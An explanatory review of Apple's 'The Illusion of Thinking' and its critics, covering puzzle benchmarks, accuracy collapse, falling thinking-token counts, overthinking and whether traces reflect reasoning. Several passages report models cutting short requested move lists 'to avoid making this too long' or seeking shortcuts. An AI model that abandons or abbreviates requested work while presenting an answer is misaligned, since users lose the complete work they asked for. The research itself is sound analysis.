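# Declining thinking effort and failure to execute given algorithms in Apple's "The Illusion of Thinking"

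## The puzzles, the models and what the paper measured

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, studies how well language models solve logic puzzles as the puzzles get bigger. Two findings surprised the researchers. Models that write out long reasoning before they answer wrote more as a puzzle grew, but near the size at which they began to fail, they wrote less, even though they had plenty of room to write more. The models also failed at about the same size even when the researchers put a correct method for solving the puzzle in the prompt.

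Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh, Keivan Alizadeh, Maxwell Horton, Samy Bengio and Mehrdad Farajtabar wrote *The Illusion of Thinking* for Apple. The paper lists Shojaee, then an intern at the company, and Mirzadeh as equal contributors. The first version appeared in June 2025 and a revised one in November. NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, accepted the paper for its 2025 meeting.

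A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. A standard model starts its answer immediately. A reasoning model first writes out its working at length, which it learned to do largely through training that rewards correct answers. This working is called the reasoning trace, and the tokens in it are called thinking tokens. The trace and the answer must together fit within the token budget, which is the maximum number of tokens the model may write in one response.

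Researchers usually test reasoning models on competition mathematics, and Shojaee and colleagues began there. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, standard models did about as well as reasoning models when both had the same token budget. Reasoning models did better on the 2024 AIME, a harder American contest, and their lead was larger on the 2025 AIME. This pattern could mean that longer reasoning helps more on harder problems, but human contestants scored higher in 2025 than in 2024, so the 2025 contest may well have been easier. The models may also have seen the older problems in training. Puzzles that keep the same rules as they get larger seemed to avoid these difficulties, but they do so only partly, since standard solutions to them are probably in the training data, as the revised paper acknowledges.

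### The four puzzles

Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and N disks of different sizes, which start in a stack on the first peg with the largest at the bottom. The player has to rebuild the stack on the third peg. Each move takes the top disk from one peg and places it on another, and no disk may rest on a smaller one. The paper numbers the disks from 1, the smallest, and the pegs from 0. Its solution for three disks is: disk 1 to peg 2, disk 2 to peg 1, disk 1 to peg 1, disk 3 to peg 2, disk 1 to peg 0, disk 2 to peg 2, disk 1 to peg 2.

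That makes seven moves, and no shorter solution exists. Before moving the largest disk, the player must move the other N − 1 disks onto the spare peg, and afterwards must move them back on top of it. If T(N) is the length of the shortest solution for N disks, then T(N) = 2T(N − 1) + 1. Since T(1) = 1, T(N) = 2^N − 1. Seven disks therefore take 127 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

In Checker Jumping, N red checkers and N blue ones face each other along a row with one empty space between them, and the two colours must swap ends. A checker may slide forward into the space or jump forward over one checker of the other colour, but it may never move backward. Each of the 2N checkers has to travel N + 1 places, and each red checker must pass each blue one with a single jump. That gives N² jumps and 2N slides, for a total of (N + 1)² − 1 moves, or 24 when N = 4.

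In River Crossing, N actors and their N agents must cross a river in a boat that holds k people and cannot travel empty. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The researchers used a two-person boat for two or three pairs and a three-person boat for more. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) gives no single formula for the number of crossings, because the number depends on both N and k. After the first crossing, each round trip can add at most k − 1 people to the far bank. With this limit alone, six people in a two-person boat would need nine crossings, but the rule about agents raises the minimum to eleven.

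Blocks World starts with N lettered blocks in two stacks and a third position empty. The player moves one top block at a time until all the blocks form a single stack that alternates blocks from the original two. The length of the shortest solution grows roughly in proportion to N.

### How the researchers ran the test

"The Illusion of Thinking" mainly compares models within the same family: Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking mode on and off, and DeepSeek's reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, with its standard counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. The researchers chose these models because they could read their reasoning traces, which OpenAI does not show for its own reasoning models. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini at medium and high effort, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a smaller model trained on R1's output. Newer models have superseded all of these, and the puzzle sizes at which they failed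 don't indicate where a current model would fail.

The token budget was 64,000 for the Claude and DeepSeek models. The results use 25 samples per model at each puzzle size, after filtering for responses that followed the requested format. The temperature, which controls how randomly each token is chosen, was 1.0, so the models drew tokens according to their own probabilities. None of them could use tools, so they could not write and run a program. Shojaee and colleagues defend this by comparing it to an exam where a student complains about having to integrate by hand when software could do it. The teacher already has the answer and wants to see whether the student understands. That is a fair reason, but it means the results only cover what a model can do by writing text, which is not how most people would solve a thousand-move puzzle.

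Each prompt contains the rules, a worked example and a required answer format. The Tower of Hanoi example is the full three-disk solution, and the River Crossing example solves the two-pair case. The prompt also instructs the model to "always include the corresponding complete list of moves" when it explores solutions in its thinking. The paper measures effort in thinking tokens, but a model that follows this instruction will write longer traces for longer solutions whether or not it is thinking harder.

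A program then extracted the move list from each response and ran it through a simulator. For Tower of Hanoi, the simulator checks that the peg exists and has a disk on it, that the named disk is on top, and that it does not land on a smaller one. One illegal move fails the whole answer, but extra moves are allowed if the puzzle ends up solved. The instructions did not always match this marking. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, quotes a Blocks World prompt that asks for the "minimum sequence of moves", and finding the shortest solution is in general much harder than finding one that works. The revised paper prints that prompt without the word "minimum".

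All-or-nothing marking is harsh on long answers. Suppose a model gets each move right 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others. It would solve five disks, which take 31 moves, about 73 per cent of the time. Its success rate would fall to 28 per cent for seven disks, 8 per cent for eight and almost zero for ten. On a graph this would look like a sudden breakdown, even though nothing about the model had changed. Lawsen does the same calculation per token but rejects it as a law of nature, because it assumes that a model cannot notice its mistakes and recover. The calculation still shows that a model could score zero while getting most moves right. The sample is also small enough that a model that fails all 25 attempts could have a true success rate of around one in ten.

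### Three regimes and a collapse

Shojaee and colleagues sort their results into three regimes. On the easiest puzzles, the standard models matched or beat the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models were more accurate. On the hardest puzzles, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero, though the reasoning models reached zero at larger puzzle sizes. A model's collapse point on a puzzle is the size at which its accuracy reaches about zero.

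A reasoning model may use many times more tokens per attempt than a standard one, so the researchers also compared the two at equal token budgets using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Shin (2025), in a reading-group review also titled *The Illusion of Thinking*, gives the example of a reasoning model that uses 10,000 tokens per attempt and a standard model that uses 1,000. A fair comparison then gives the standard model ten attempts for each one by the reasoning model. The three regimes also appear on this measure, and both kinds of model still failed on the hardest puzzles when given extra attempts.

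Shin objects that the boundaries between easy, medium and hard seem to come from the models' scores and not from any independent measure of difficulty. The objection looks right, because if "hard" means "where all models fail", then it is true by definition that all models fail on hard puzzles. But even without the labels, the curves show that as N rises within one puzzle, the standard model is at first level with or ahead of the reasoning model, then the reasoning model leads, and then neither solves anything.

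On Tower of Hanoi, accuracy began to fall at about seven or eight disks. The models mostly failed River Crossing from three pairs up, and the paper places the collapse on Checker Jumping at N = 4, which takes 24 moves. On Blocks World, DeepSeek-R1 did not collapse until about 30 blocks. Solution length does not predict difficulty across puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking was almost perfect on five-disk Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed on three-pair River Crossing, which takes eleven.

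Lawsen attributes the greater difficulty of the shorter puzzle to the number of choices at each step. Someone who knows the method for Tower of Hanoi has almost nothing to decide at any move, however many moves there are, whereas other puzzles require search. Shojaee and colleagues reply that at these small sizes the search for an eleven-move crossing is far smaller than the search for a 255-move Hanoi solution. They suspect that the models are more familiar with Tower of Hanoi, because the web has many examples of it but few worked River Crossings with more than two pairs. The two explanations overlap, because a model that learned the Hanoi method in training does not need to search. Neither side measured what was in the training data, so the familiarity explanation remains a plausible guess.

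### What the November revision changed

The revised paper drops every Tower of Hanoi puzzle above twelve disks because no model could have listed all the moves within its token budget. By Lawsen's count, a move takes about ten tokens, so the 4,095 moves for twelve disks need about 41,000 tokens, which fits the budget, while the 8,191 moves for thirteen need about 82,000, which does not. Removing these puzzles does not change where accuracy collapses, since an answer for eight disks takes only about 2,600 tokens.

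River Crossing also needed correcting. The paper's first version included puzzles with six or more pairs and a three-person boat. The models scored zero on these, but Lawsen pointed out in a comment dated 10 June 2025 that they have no solution. Lawsen had written the comment largely with Anthropic's Claude Opus and intended it as satire, which Shin learned only after discussing it as serious research. Its mathematics was still sound. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) gives the exact rule for N pairs and a boat with k seats: everyone can always cross if k is at least 4, and with a smaller boat only if N is at most 2k − 1. Two seats are therefore enough for up to three pairs, and three seats for up to five.

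The revision keeps only the cases below six pairs. It says the puzzle's "dynamics shift considerably" from six pairs on, where the boat needs four seats, but this is an indirect way of saying that the removed cases had no solution. Its stronger point is that most of the models tested had already collapsed at three pairs, where a solution exists, so removing the impossible cases does not remove that failure.

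In the revision, the researchers also respond to critics who blamed the collapse on chance, arguing that a long enough run of random draws is bound to include a bad one. They reran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, where the model always takes the likeliest token, and it did no better. On Tower of Hanoi it collapsed at eight disks instead of nine; with sampling, it had solved 18.2 per cent at eight. On Blocks World it collapsed at four blocks, where it had solved 44.1 per cent with sampling. This rules out random draws as the main cause but leaves compounding error as a possibility, because the likeliest token can also be wrong and a long answer has more places for errors to occur.

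Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better on River Crossing than the Apple team's models. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave it only solvable cases, ten times each, and it reliably solved a hundred pairs with a four-person boat, an answer of up to 200 moves. This case is easier than its length suggests, because the boat holds two whole pairs, so one pair can ferry the others across in turn without separating any actor from their agent. Gemini used the most tokens and succeeded least often with four and five pairs in a three-person boat. It had little trouble with the two-person boat, including the three-pair, eleven-move puzzle on which most of the Apple team's models had collapsed.

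## Thinking tokens fell as puzzles approached the collapse point

Shojaee and colleagues counted the thinking tokens in each response and plotted them against problem size, N. For most combinations of model and puzzle, the average rose with N, peaked close to the collapse point and then fell, even though the puzzles kept getting harder. The fall was most pronounced in the two versions of o3-mini and milder in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The paper shows these counts only as graphs, so values read from them are approximate.

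The researchers found the drop strange because the models mostly had plenty of their token budget left. They called it "a fundamental scaling limitation" in how current reasoning models think. If they are right, a larger budget would not help on hard puzzles, because the models would leave the extra tokens unused.

The curves alone don't establish that. A model might also write less because it stops once the answer looks too long to write out, or because its trace summarises moves that it would have listed on a smaller puzzle. Reading the traces could help separate these possibilities, but OpenAI hides those of o3-mini, the model with the steepest fall. The company does report how many thinking tokens o3-mini uses, so the researchers could plot the number without seeing what the model had stopped writing.

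### How much of the budget was left

In an early reaction to the paper, Willison's *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper* described puzzles that grow until even reasoning models "run out of output tokens". We can check this for Tower of Hanoi using Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move. The last column below shows how much of the 64,000-token budget remains for thinking if the model saves enough for one complete answer.

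| Disks | Moves | Tokens for one full list | Tokens left for thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 61,450 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 53,770 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 23,050 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | none |

At eight disks, where accuracy was already collapsing, the answer needs only 4 per cent of the token budget. Lawsen counted with OpenAI's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and other companies' tokenizers split text differently. But even at twenty tokens per move, the answer would need 8 per cent, so lack of room can't explain the failures at this size.

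The prompt asked for the full list of moves in both the thinking and the answer. With twelve disks, two lists come to 81,900 tokens, more than the budget allowed, so a model that followed the instructions exactly could not finish. A model that wrote the list only in its answer still had to keep its thinking under about 23,000 tokens. The budget may therefore have forced some of the fall at the largest sizes. It doesn't explain a fall that had already begun by ten disks, where there was room for six full lists.

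The request for full lists also distorts thinking tokens as a measure of effort, because written-out moves count towards the total, and the number of moves in a Tower of Hanoi solution roughly doubles with every disk. A trace for eight disks that lists the whole solution twice would use 5,100 tokens on the moves alone, while a trace for ten disks that states the general method, lists thirty moves and stops would use about 300 on moves. The second trace looks like far less thinking, but the model may have searched just as hard in both cases. Shojaee and colleagues extracted the move lists from Claude's traces for a different analysis, so they could have subtracted them here, but their curves include all thinking tokens.

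### Stopping before the limit

An early version of Lawsen's comment attributed the collapse to the token limit. It assumed that a model writes out the whole list of moves again at each step of its reasoning. For a solution of M moves, that takes 10 × (1 + 2 + … + M) tokens, or about 5 × (2^N)² for N disks. The total passes 64,000 between six and seven disks, close to where accuracy began to fall. This match would have been strong evidence for the explanation if models worked this way, but readers pointed out that they don't. On large puzzles, models go straight to the final list.

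With that assumption corrected, the number of tokens needed grows only in proportion to the number of moves, and Lawsen concedes that most models collapse well before the budget runs out. (The mistake came from a human who read a draft; Claude Opus's version had assumed linear growth.) In the corrected comment, Lawsen argues that the models stop on their own, perhaps because they misjudge how much they can write. He bases this on a single output, in which a model cuts short a Tower of Hanoi solution "to avoid making this too long".

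That output came from an informal replication by a pseudonymous Twitter user, @scaling01. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes more of the user's findings in *Give Me a Reason(ing Model)*, a collection of reactions to the paper. Token use peaked at around nine to eleven disks, where the models also began declining to write out every move. Above about seven disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet stated the algorithm and gave its answer without working through individual moves in the trace. This second finding matters for Apple's curves because they count only thinking tokens. If a model starts listing moves only in its answer, the count falls even though the model still writes out the solution.

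Goedecke (2025), in *The illusion of "The Illusion of Thinking"*, ran some of the Apple prompts on DeepSeek-R1 and read the traces. Given ten disks, the model calculated that it needed 1,023 moves, wrote that "generating all those moves manually is impossible" and began to look for a shortcut. On smaller puzzles it wrote that the job would be tedious but did it anyway. Goedecke concludes that beyond a certain puzzle size, the test stops measuring whether a model can carry out the method and starts measuring whether it can find a way to avoid doing so. That would explain the fall in tokens, since a model writes less when it doesn't try to work through every move.

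This is a good description of that one trace. Goedecke had no access to other models' traces and said they could prove the explanation wrong. Goedecke thought the best objection was that the models also failed puzzles with far fewer moves. Checker Jumping with four checkers a side takes 24 moves, or a few hundred tokens, which is short enough to write out. Length might explain the falling curve on Tower of Hanoi, but it can't fully explain the decline if the same thing happens on puzzles with short answers.

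Kevin Bryan, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, offers a more general explanation. He argues that reinforcement learning trains reasoning models to give approximate answers, much as a person would with only five minutes for a problem that takes an hour. If so, the point at which a model stops results from its training rather than a fundamental limit, and different training could move it.

In the revised version of "The Illusion of Thinking," Shojaee and colleagues respond to the claim that models run out of tokens by pointing out that the first illegal move usually comes long before the budget could run out. This is a good answer to that claim, and it also means that many of the failed answers were not correct solutions that the model had cut short. But it doesn't really address Goedecke's claim that models stop early, because a model that has given up on the full method and is guessing at a shortcut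 could also make illegal moves.

### Asking for a few moves at a time

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro would do better on Tower of Hanoi if it could give the solution in a series of short answers. They asked the model for a fixed number of moves, updated the position and sent a new request that started from there. They ran ten trials at each size from three to ten disks, and the model still failed consistently from about eight disks up.

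This is strong evidence against the idea that answer length causes the collapse. It is weaker evidence against compounding error, because the model still has to get all 255 moves right even when they are split among separate requests.

The total number of tokens per trial also fell from eight disks up, as in the Apple study. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from this, because a mistake ended the trial, and a trial that failed on the first request used few tokens however hard the puzzle was. They prefer the average number of tokens per request, which rose with the number of disks while the model could still solve the puzzle and fell once it could not. They interpret the fall as a sign that the model had implicitly recognised that the task was beyond it.

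The per-request figure is better, because every request at a given size is for the same number of moves and the model has no long list to abbreviate. But the researchers go too far when they say it doesn't depend on where a trial fails. On large puzzles most trials ended early, so the average comes mainly from requests near the start. If the opening moves take less thought than later ones, the average will fall even if the model puts the same effort into every request. Comparing only the first request at each size would have avoided this problem.

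In a second version of the experiment, two copies of the model took turns proposing the next few moves, with a shared record of the moves so far. The pair did worse than the single model and began to struggle at only four disks, but its token use stayed high when it failed. In most trials, the two copies made legal moves back and forth without getting closer to a solution. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues suggest that the agents still judged the puzzle to be solvable. A simpler explanation is that an illegal move ended the single model's trial, while the pair avoided illegal moves and could continue for a long time without progress. Total tokens may depend more on how a trial ended than on the model's effort.

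In their River Crossing results, Gemini used the most tokens on the cases it failed most often, four and five pairs with a three-person boat, so these results don't show a fall. The researchers attribute this to those two cases having very few valid solutions. Here token use followed the difficulty of finding a solution rather than the length of the answer.

### How often models cite length

Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) test the stopping explanation most directly in *Lost in Context*. They gave six reasoning models Tower of Hanoi puzzles with two to twelve disks, with 30 problems at each of nine sizes. They then used other language models to search the traces for remarks that the full answer would be too long to write. They call this pattern "context anxiety", though their method detects only the remarks and doesn't show that the models feel anxious.

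They classed 73.4 per cent of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failures and 66.3 per cent of DeepSeek-R1's as the model giving up while citing length. Both models were in the Apple study, so Lawsen and Goedecke had noticed a real and common behaviour. The share was much lower for the other four models, at 41.6 per cent for Kimi K2 Thinking, 19.7 for o4-mini, 10.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5.1 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

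Those four models also collapsed at similar puzzle sizes. With ten disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 8 per cent of the puzzles, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 16 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 3 per cent. If concern about length were the main cause of failure, the models that seldom mention it should have solved much larger puzzles. Accuracy was about 15 percentage points lower when models made such remarks, after the researchers adjusted for differences between models and puzzle sizes, but a model that is already struggling may be more likely to make them.

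The link between these remarks and shorter responses is too weak to support the stopping explanation. Among wrong answers, those with remarks about length used more tokens than those without, possibly because the remarks are more common on bigger puzzles. But among correct answers, the remarks still went with about 2,300 extra tokens when the researchers held model and puzzle size constant. On a second task, finding the shortest path through a grid, the remarks went with shorter responses.

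The detector is also imprecise. On a sample of 50 hand-labelled traces, it had a false-positive rate of 21.2 per cent and missed 20 per cent of the traces that the labellers had flagged. The model's statement that it lacked room was also sometimes correct. In this study's wordier answer format, a move takes about 25 tokens with Claude's tokenizer, so twelve disks need about 102,000 tokens, but the limit for the Claude models was 64,000. By Igbinedion and colleagues' own figures, this puzzle did not fit within the limits, although they say that all their puzzles did.

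They then ran a training experiment, which is more informative than the correlations. They further trained GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, on reasoning traces that led to correct solutions and contained no remarks about length. On seven-disk puzzles, a size they had left out of training, the detected rate of such remarks fell from 63 to 34 per cent. The model also wrote more, up to 38,000 tokens even when it failed. So a modest amount of training can change how soon a model gives up, which is hard to reconcile with a fundamental limit on effort. But accuracy on seven-disk puzzles barely improved, rising from one to two of the 30 problems (3.3 to 6.7 per cent).

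### Other tasks and newer models

No one appears to have directly repeated Apple's thinking-token measurements with the models of late 2026. The closest evidence comes from other tasks and is mixed.

Before the Apple paper came out, *Reasoning Effort and Problem Complexity* (Estermann and Wattenhofer, 2025) reported a similar fall in o3-mini's token use on Tents, a puzzle in which the player places tents beside trees on a grid. The model used more tokens as the grid grew to about 100 cells and fewer after that, and none of the models tested solved a grid larger than 100 cells. The answer is only the completed grid, or 100 numbers for 100 cells, so answer length can hardly explain the fall. This makes the result the best support for the Apple team's reading, at least for o3-mini. The other models in the study, including DeepSeek-R1, did not show the same pattern, so R1's fall in the Apple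 study may have had more to do with the long answers that some of Apple's puzzles require.

Newer models have kept using more tokens as puzzles got harder, even as their accuracy approached zero. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 21 kinds of grid puzzle at four levels of difficulty. From the easiest level to the hardest, DeepSeek V3.2's average rose from about 7,700 tokens to 36,800, while its accuracy fell from 77.1 per cent to zero. Kimi K2's average rose from about 10,600 tokens to 61,300, and it solved 1 per cent of the hardest puzzles. GPT-5 also used the most tokens on the hardest puzzles, where its accuracy fell to 5.7 per cent.

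These results rule out a general law that models write less as they begin to fail. Token use could still peak at a higher difficulty, since only the top level lies at or near the collapse, and an average over 21 puzzles could hide a fall on some of them. Qwen 3's token use had almost levelled off, rising from about 23,100 at the third level to 23,600 at the fourth, where the model solved nothing.

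Two other studies also found that token use rises with difficulty. In *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several cognitive skills, average token use across models grew roughly exponentially with item difficulty. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini models' thinking tokens grew in proportion to plan complexity in Blocks World. But the Gemini models were succeeding at those tasks, and token use in the Apple paper also rises while the models succeed.

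The best recent evidence for a fall comes from mathematics. In *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026) tested models on 113 problems, most of them unsolved, and sorted the problems into four levels, from already solved to those whose solution would be a major breakthrough. In failed attempts, average token use was lower at the highest level than at the lowest for three models. It fell from 79,100 to 54,800 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, from 101,700 to 73,900 for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 31,300 to 19,900 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while Kimi K2.6 showed no such fall. Wang and colleagues interpret this decline as models giving up sooner on harder problems.

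Many of these problems ask for a single formula, so answer length does not obviously explain why the models stopped. The comparison is fragile, however, because the lowest level has only ten problems. Each of the three models solved three of them, which leaves seven failed attempts per model to compare with the hardest level. Wang and colleagues also used their own judgement to assign the unsolved problems to levels. Failure in itself did not go with less writing, since across the whole benchmark DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 63,000 tokens when it was wrong and 24,700 when it was right.

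## What the reasoning traces showed on easy, medium and hard puzzles

Shojaee and colleagues examined Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning traces on all four puzzles to see whether the model ever reached a correct solution and what it did next. Token counts measure only how much a model wrote.

"The Illusion of Thinking" used pattern matching to pull every list of moves out of a reasoning trace, searching for the text "moves =" and for other bracketed lists that looked like solutions. The program removed comments, put the moves into a standard format and dropped anything that wasn't a valid list. It kept only the first copy of any list that was repeated within a trace. It recorded each list's position as a fraction of the trace's length, so that short and long traces could be compared. The puzzle simulator then marked each list right or wrong and recorded where the wrong ones first failed.

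### Early, late or never

For Tower of Hanoi, the researchers divided the traces into segments and calculated the share of correct lists in each. With one to four disks, correct lists came early, and accuracy then fell or fluctuated. With five to seven disks, accuracy rose slightly as the trace went on. With eight or more, it stayed near zero throughout. These results roughly match the three accuracy regimes.

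Shojaee and colleagues interpret the pattern on easy puzzles as overthinking, in which the model finds the answer and then wastes tokens exploring wrong alternatives. On medium puzzles, they think it corrects itself only after a long search through wrong solutions. On hard puzzles, they think it often sticks with an early wrong answer and wastes the rest of its token budget.

The interpretation of the medium puzzles is the best supported. The program keeps only the first copy of each list, so a correct list that appears late is one the model had not written before.

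The lack of correct solutions in the traces on hard puzzles adds little to what the final answers already showed. Almost all of those answers were wrong, and the model would probably have submitted a correct list of moves if it had written one in its trace. The traces do rule out the explanation that the model regularly found the solution and then replaced it with a wrong one.

Fixation is harder to establish with this method. A model stuck on one wrong answer would write the same list repeatedly, but the program discards repeats, so only one early wrong list would remain. A model that tried one list and then reasoned in prose would leave the same record. The claim that the model wastes its remaining budget also fits poorly with the fall in thinking tokens, since the models mostly left much of that budget unused.

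Evidence from other tasks is mixed. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) reports that when a model's first reasoning step is wrong, its final answer is likely to be wrong too. This is consistent with fixation, although a difficult question could cause both errors. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) reports nearly the opposite problem on hard competition mathematics, where DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview often abandoned promising approaches too early. They also switched approaches more often in incorrect responses.

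### One answer written seven times

The revised Apple paper includes an abridged trace of Claude solving Tower of Hanoi with two disks. Claude finds the three necessary moves straight away: disk 1 to peg 1, disk 2 to peg 2, disk 1 to peg 2. It then goes over the solution six more times, giving the same correct list each time, and writes in the last of these that it is "overthinking this".

Some of this checking was prompted by what looked to the model like a typo in the goal description, which it read as mentioning disk 1 on the third peg but not disk 2. It considers whether the goal might be to move only one disk, decides that this makes no sense, and returns to the same question two checks later. The printed prompt template would not produce this error if filled in correctly, so either something went wrong when the researchers filled it in or the model misread the prompt.

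Later, the model checks that three moves is the minimum, explaining that the problem asks for the "minimum sequence of moves". The printed Tower of Hanoi prompt doesn't contain the word "minimum", but Lawsen quoted the same phrase from the Blocks World prompt. If Claude's prompt included that phrase, this check was sensible too.

Repeated checking of this kind is common. *Revisiting Overthinking in Long Chain-of-Thought from the Perspective of Self-Doubt* (2025) classed more than 80 per cent of one model's responses on three sets of mathematics problems as overthinking. On MATH-500, the hardest of the three, the model rechecked results that were already correct in nearly 60 per cent of cases.

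The two-disk trace doesn't show the model exploring wrong alternatives, though Shojaee and colleagues say this happens on easy puzzles. Their program would count the trace's seven correct lists as one, near the start. If the model had also tried one wrong list near the end, the program would have counted that too, and accuracy would have appeared to fall from 100 per cent to zero.

Suppose ten traces each give the correct list in the first half and repeat it six times in the second. Two of them also give one wrong list each in the second half. If we count every list, the second half has 60 correct lists and two wrong ones, so its accuracy is 97 per cent. If we remove repeats, only the two wrong lists remain in the second half, and its accuracy is zero.

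Tower of Hanoi makes this problem worse because it has only one shortest solution. Once the model has written it, any new list must either be wrong or contain unnecessary moves, so accuracy among new lists is likely to fall after the first success, even if the model rarely changes its answer. The counting rule could exaggerate the decline considerably, though it can't explain all of it, because accuracy would not fall unless some traces contained wrong lists. A second graph that included the repeats would show how large the exaggeration is.

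### A missed violation in River Crossing

The other published trace shows Claude failing River Crossing with two pairs. The prompt's worked example was a valid solution to this exact puzzle. In that solution, actor 2 and agent 2 cross, agent 2 returns, the two agents cross, agent 1 returns, and actor 1 and agent 1 cross.

Claude tries this opening and rejects it. It writes that after agent 2 returns, actor 1 is with agent 2 without agent 1, although agent 1 is on the same bank. It rejects the mirror image, in which pair 1 goes first, for the same mistaken reason. It also wrongly rules out sending the two actors across together.

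Claude then uses the pair 1 opening anyway, without mentioning that it had just rejected it. Actor 1 is now alone on the far bank. Claude sends actor 2 and agent 2 across, which leaves actor 1 with agent 2 while agent 1 is on the other side. This does break the rule, but Claude misses it, writes "Perfect!" and submits the solution. The researchers' note on this move puts the violation on the left bank, but the trace shows it on the right. Sending the two agents across instead would have led to a correct solution.

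Claude tried several openings, including two that work, but it misapplied the rule in both directions, rejecting valid moves and accepting invalid ones. Neither overthinking nor fixation describes this failure well. The extraction method would probably miss most of it, because the rejected openings appear as single moves in prose and the only complete list is the final wrong one. The researchers also chose this single trace as an example of failure, so it can't be used to estimate how often the model makes such mistakes.

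### Whether the extra thinking helps

The first detailed study of overthinking came six months before the Apple paper. In *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) asked several models to add 2 and 3. QwQ-32B-Preview wrote 13 solutions in 901 tokens, although the first was correct and took only 39. Across sets of mathematics problems, the first solution was correct in more than 92 per cent of the responses that contained a correct answer. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 4.6 solutions on the easier MATH-500 problems and 3.9 on the harder ones.

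Chen and colleagues count everything after the first correct answer as inefficient, including repeats. By that definition, the two-disk trace clearly shows overthinking. The Apple graphs leave out repeats, so they measure something different.

If the extra text is wasted, removing it should not reduce accuracy. Chen and colleagues trained QwQ-32B-Preview on its own responses with redundant solutions removed, and its token use on MATH-500 fell by 48.6 per cent with no loss of accuracy. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tracked every answer, including repeats, in the traces of eight models on mathematics problems. Over 90 per cent of the later answers confirmed the previous one, and for most models fewer than 2 per cent corrected a mistake. Stopping early reduced token use by 24.5 per cent but lowered accuracy by up to 2.9 per cent.

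Another way to shorten traces is to make models less likely to write words such as "wait" and "hmm", which often begin another round of checking. Ding, Chen and colleagues did this with a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 in *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025). This shortened responses on MATH-500 by about 1,000 tokens each, with little loss of accuracy. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) reports a similar result from penalising 50 such words in models compressed to lower numerical precision.

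These savings have a limit. In *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter version of R1 answered 41.4 per cent of a set of difficult science questions correctly with 2,000 thinking tokens, 55.6 per cent with 10,000 and 53.1 per cent with 16,000. Stopping at 2,000 tokens instead of 10,000 therefore lowered accuracy much more than continuing to 16,000 did.

More recent studies cut a trace at many points and make the model answer from each one. This is a better test than extracting lists, because it measures what the model would have answered at each point. Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with six models in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*. On average, 64.3 per cent of thinking tokens came after accuracy had first peaked, and accuracy at the end of the trace was 9.03 percentage points below the peak.

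That drop may be overstated, because Guan and colleagues estimated accuracy at each point from 16 answers, and the highest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high. On MATH-500, their easiest set for comparison with Apple's small puzzles, 78.8 per cent of tokens came after the peak, but accuracy fell by only 1.83 points. This suggests that the extra thinking on easy problems is mostly redundant and seldom leads the model away from a correct answer.

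Overthinking can, however, lead a model from a correct answer to a wrong one. *Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, 2026) calls this harmful overthinking and distinguishes it from verbose overthinking, where the model keeps its correct answer. The paper mainly tested models that answer questions about images. Stopping each trace at the first point where the model could answer correctly raised accuracy by nearly 10 percentage points on average, but this requires knowing the answer in advance.

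It also counts lucky guesses as correct answers. Caldarella and colleagues respond that harmful overthinking was more common on open-ended questions (24 per cent) than on multiple-choice ones (11 per cent), even though lucky guesses should be more common on multiple choice. Ordinary early stopping cut verbose overthinking by up to half but did not reduce the harmful kind, in which a model abandons a correct answer.

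### Whether a trace shows how the model reached its answer

When the Apple researchers write that a model explores, corrects itself or fixates, they treat its trace as a record of how it reached its answer. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, thinks this is a mistake. In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), he, Valmeekam and colleagues point out that training usually rewards only the final answer, so a trace can help a model without being a valid argument for that answer.

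Their main evidence comes from models they trained to find paths through mazes. Each training example contained a maze, the steps a standard search algorithm took to solve it, and the correct path. In one version, the researchers swapped the steps between examples, so each maze came with the steps for a different one. The resulting models still found correct paths at a high rate. Accuracy dropped only when the training data mixed correct and swapped steps, which suggests that a consistent pattern mattered more than what the steps meant.

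In another experiment, they gave a model trained on complex mazes an open space with no walls, which the search algorithm could solve with almost no work. The model often wrote extremely long traces and still failed. Apparent overthinking, in the form of a long trace on an easy puzzle, may therefore mean only that the puzzle is unlike those in the training data.

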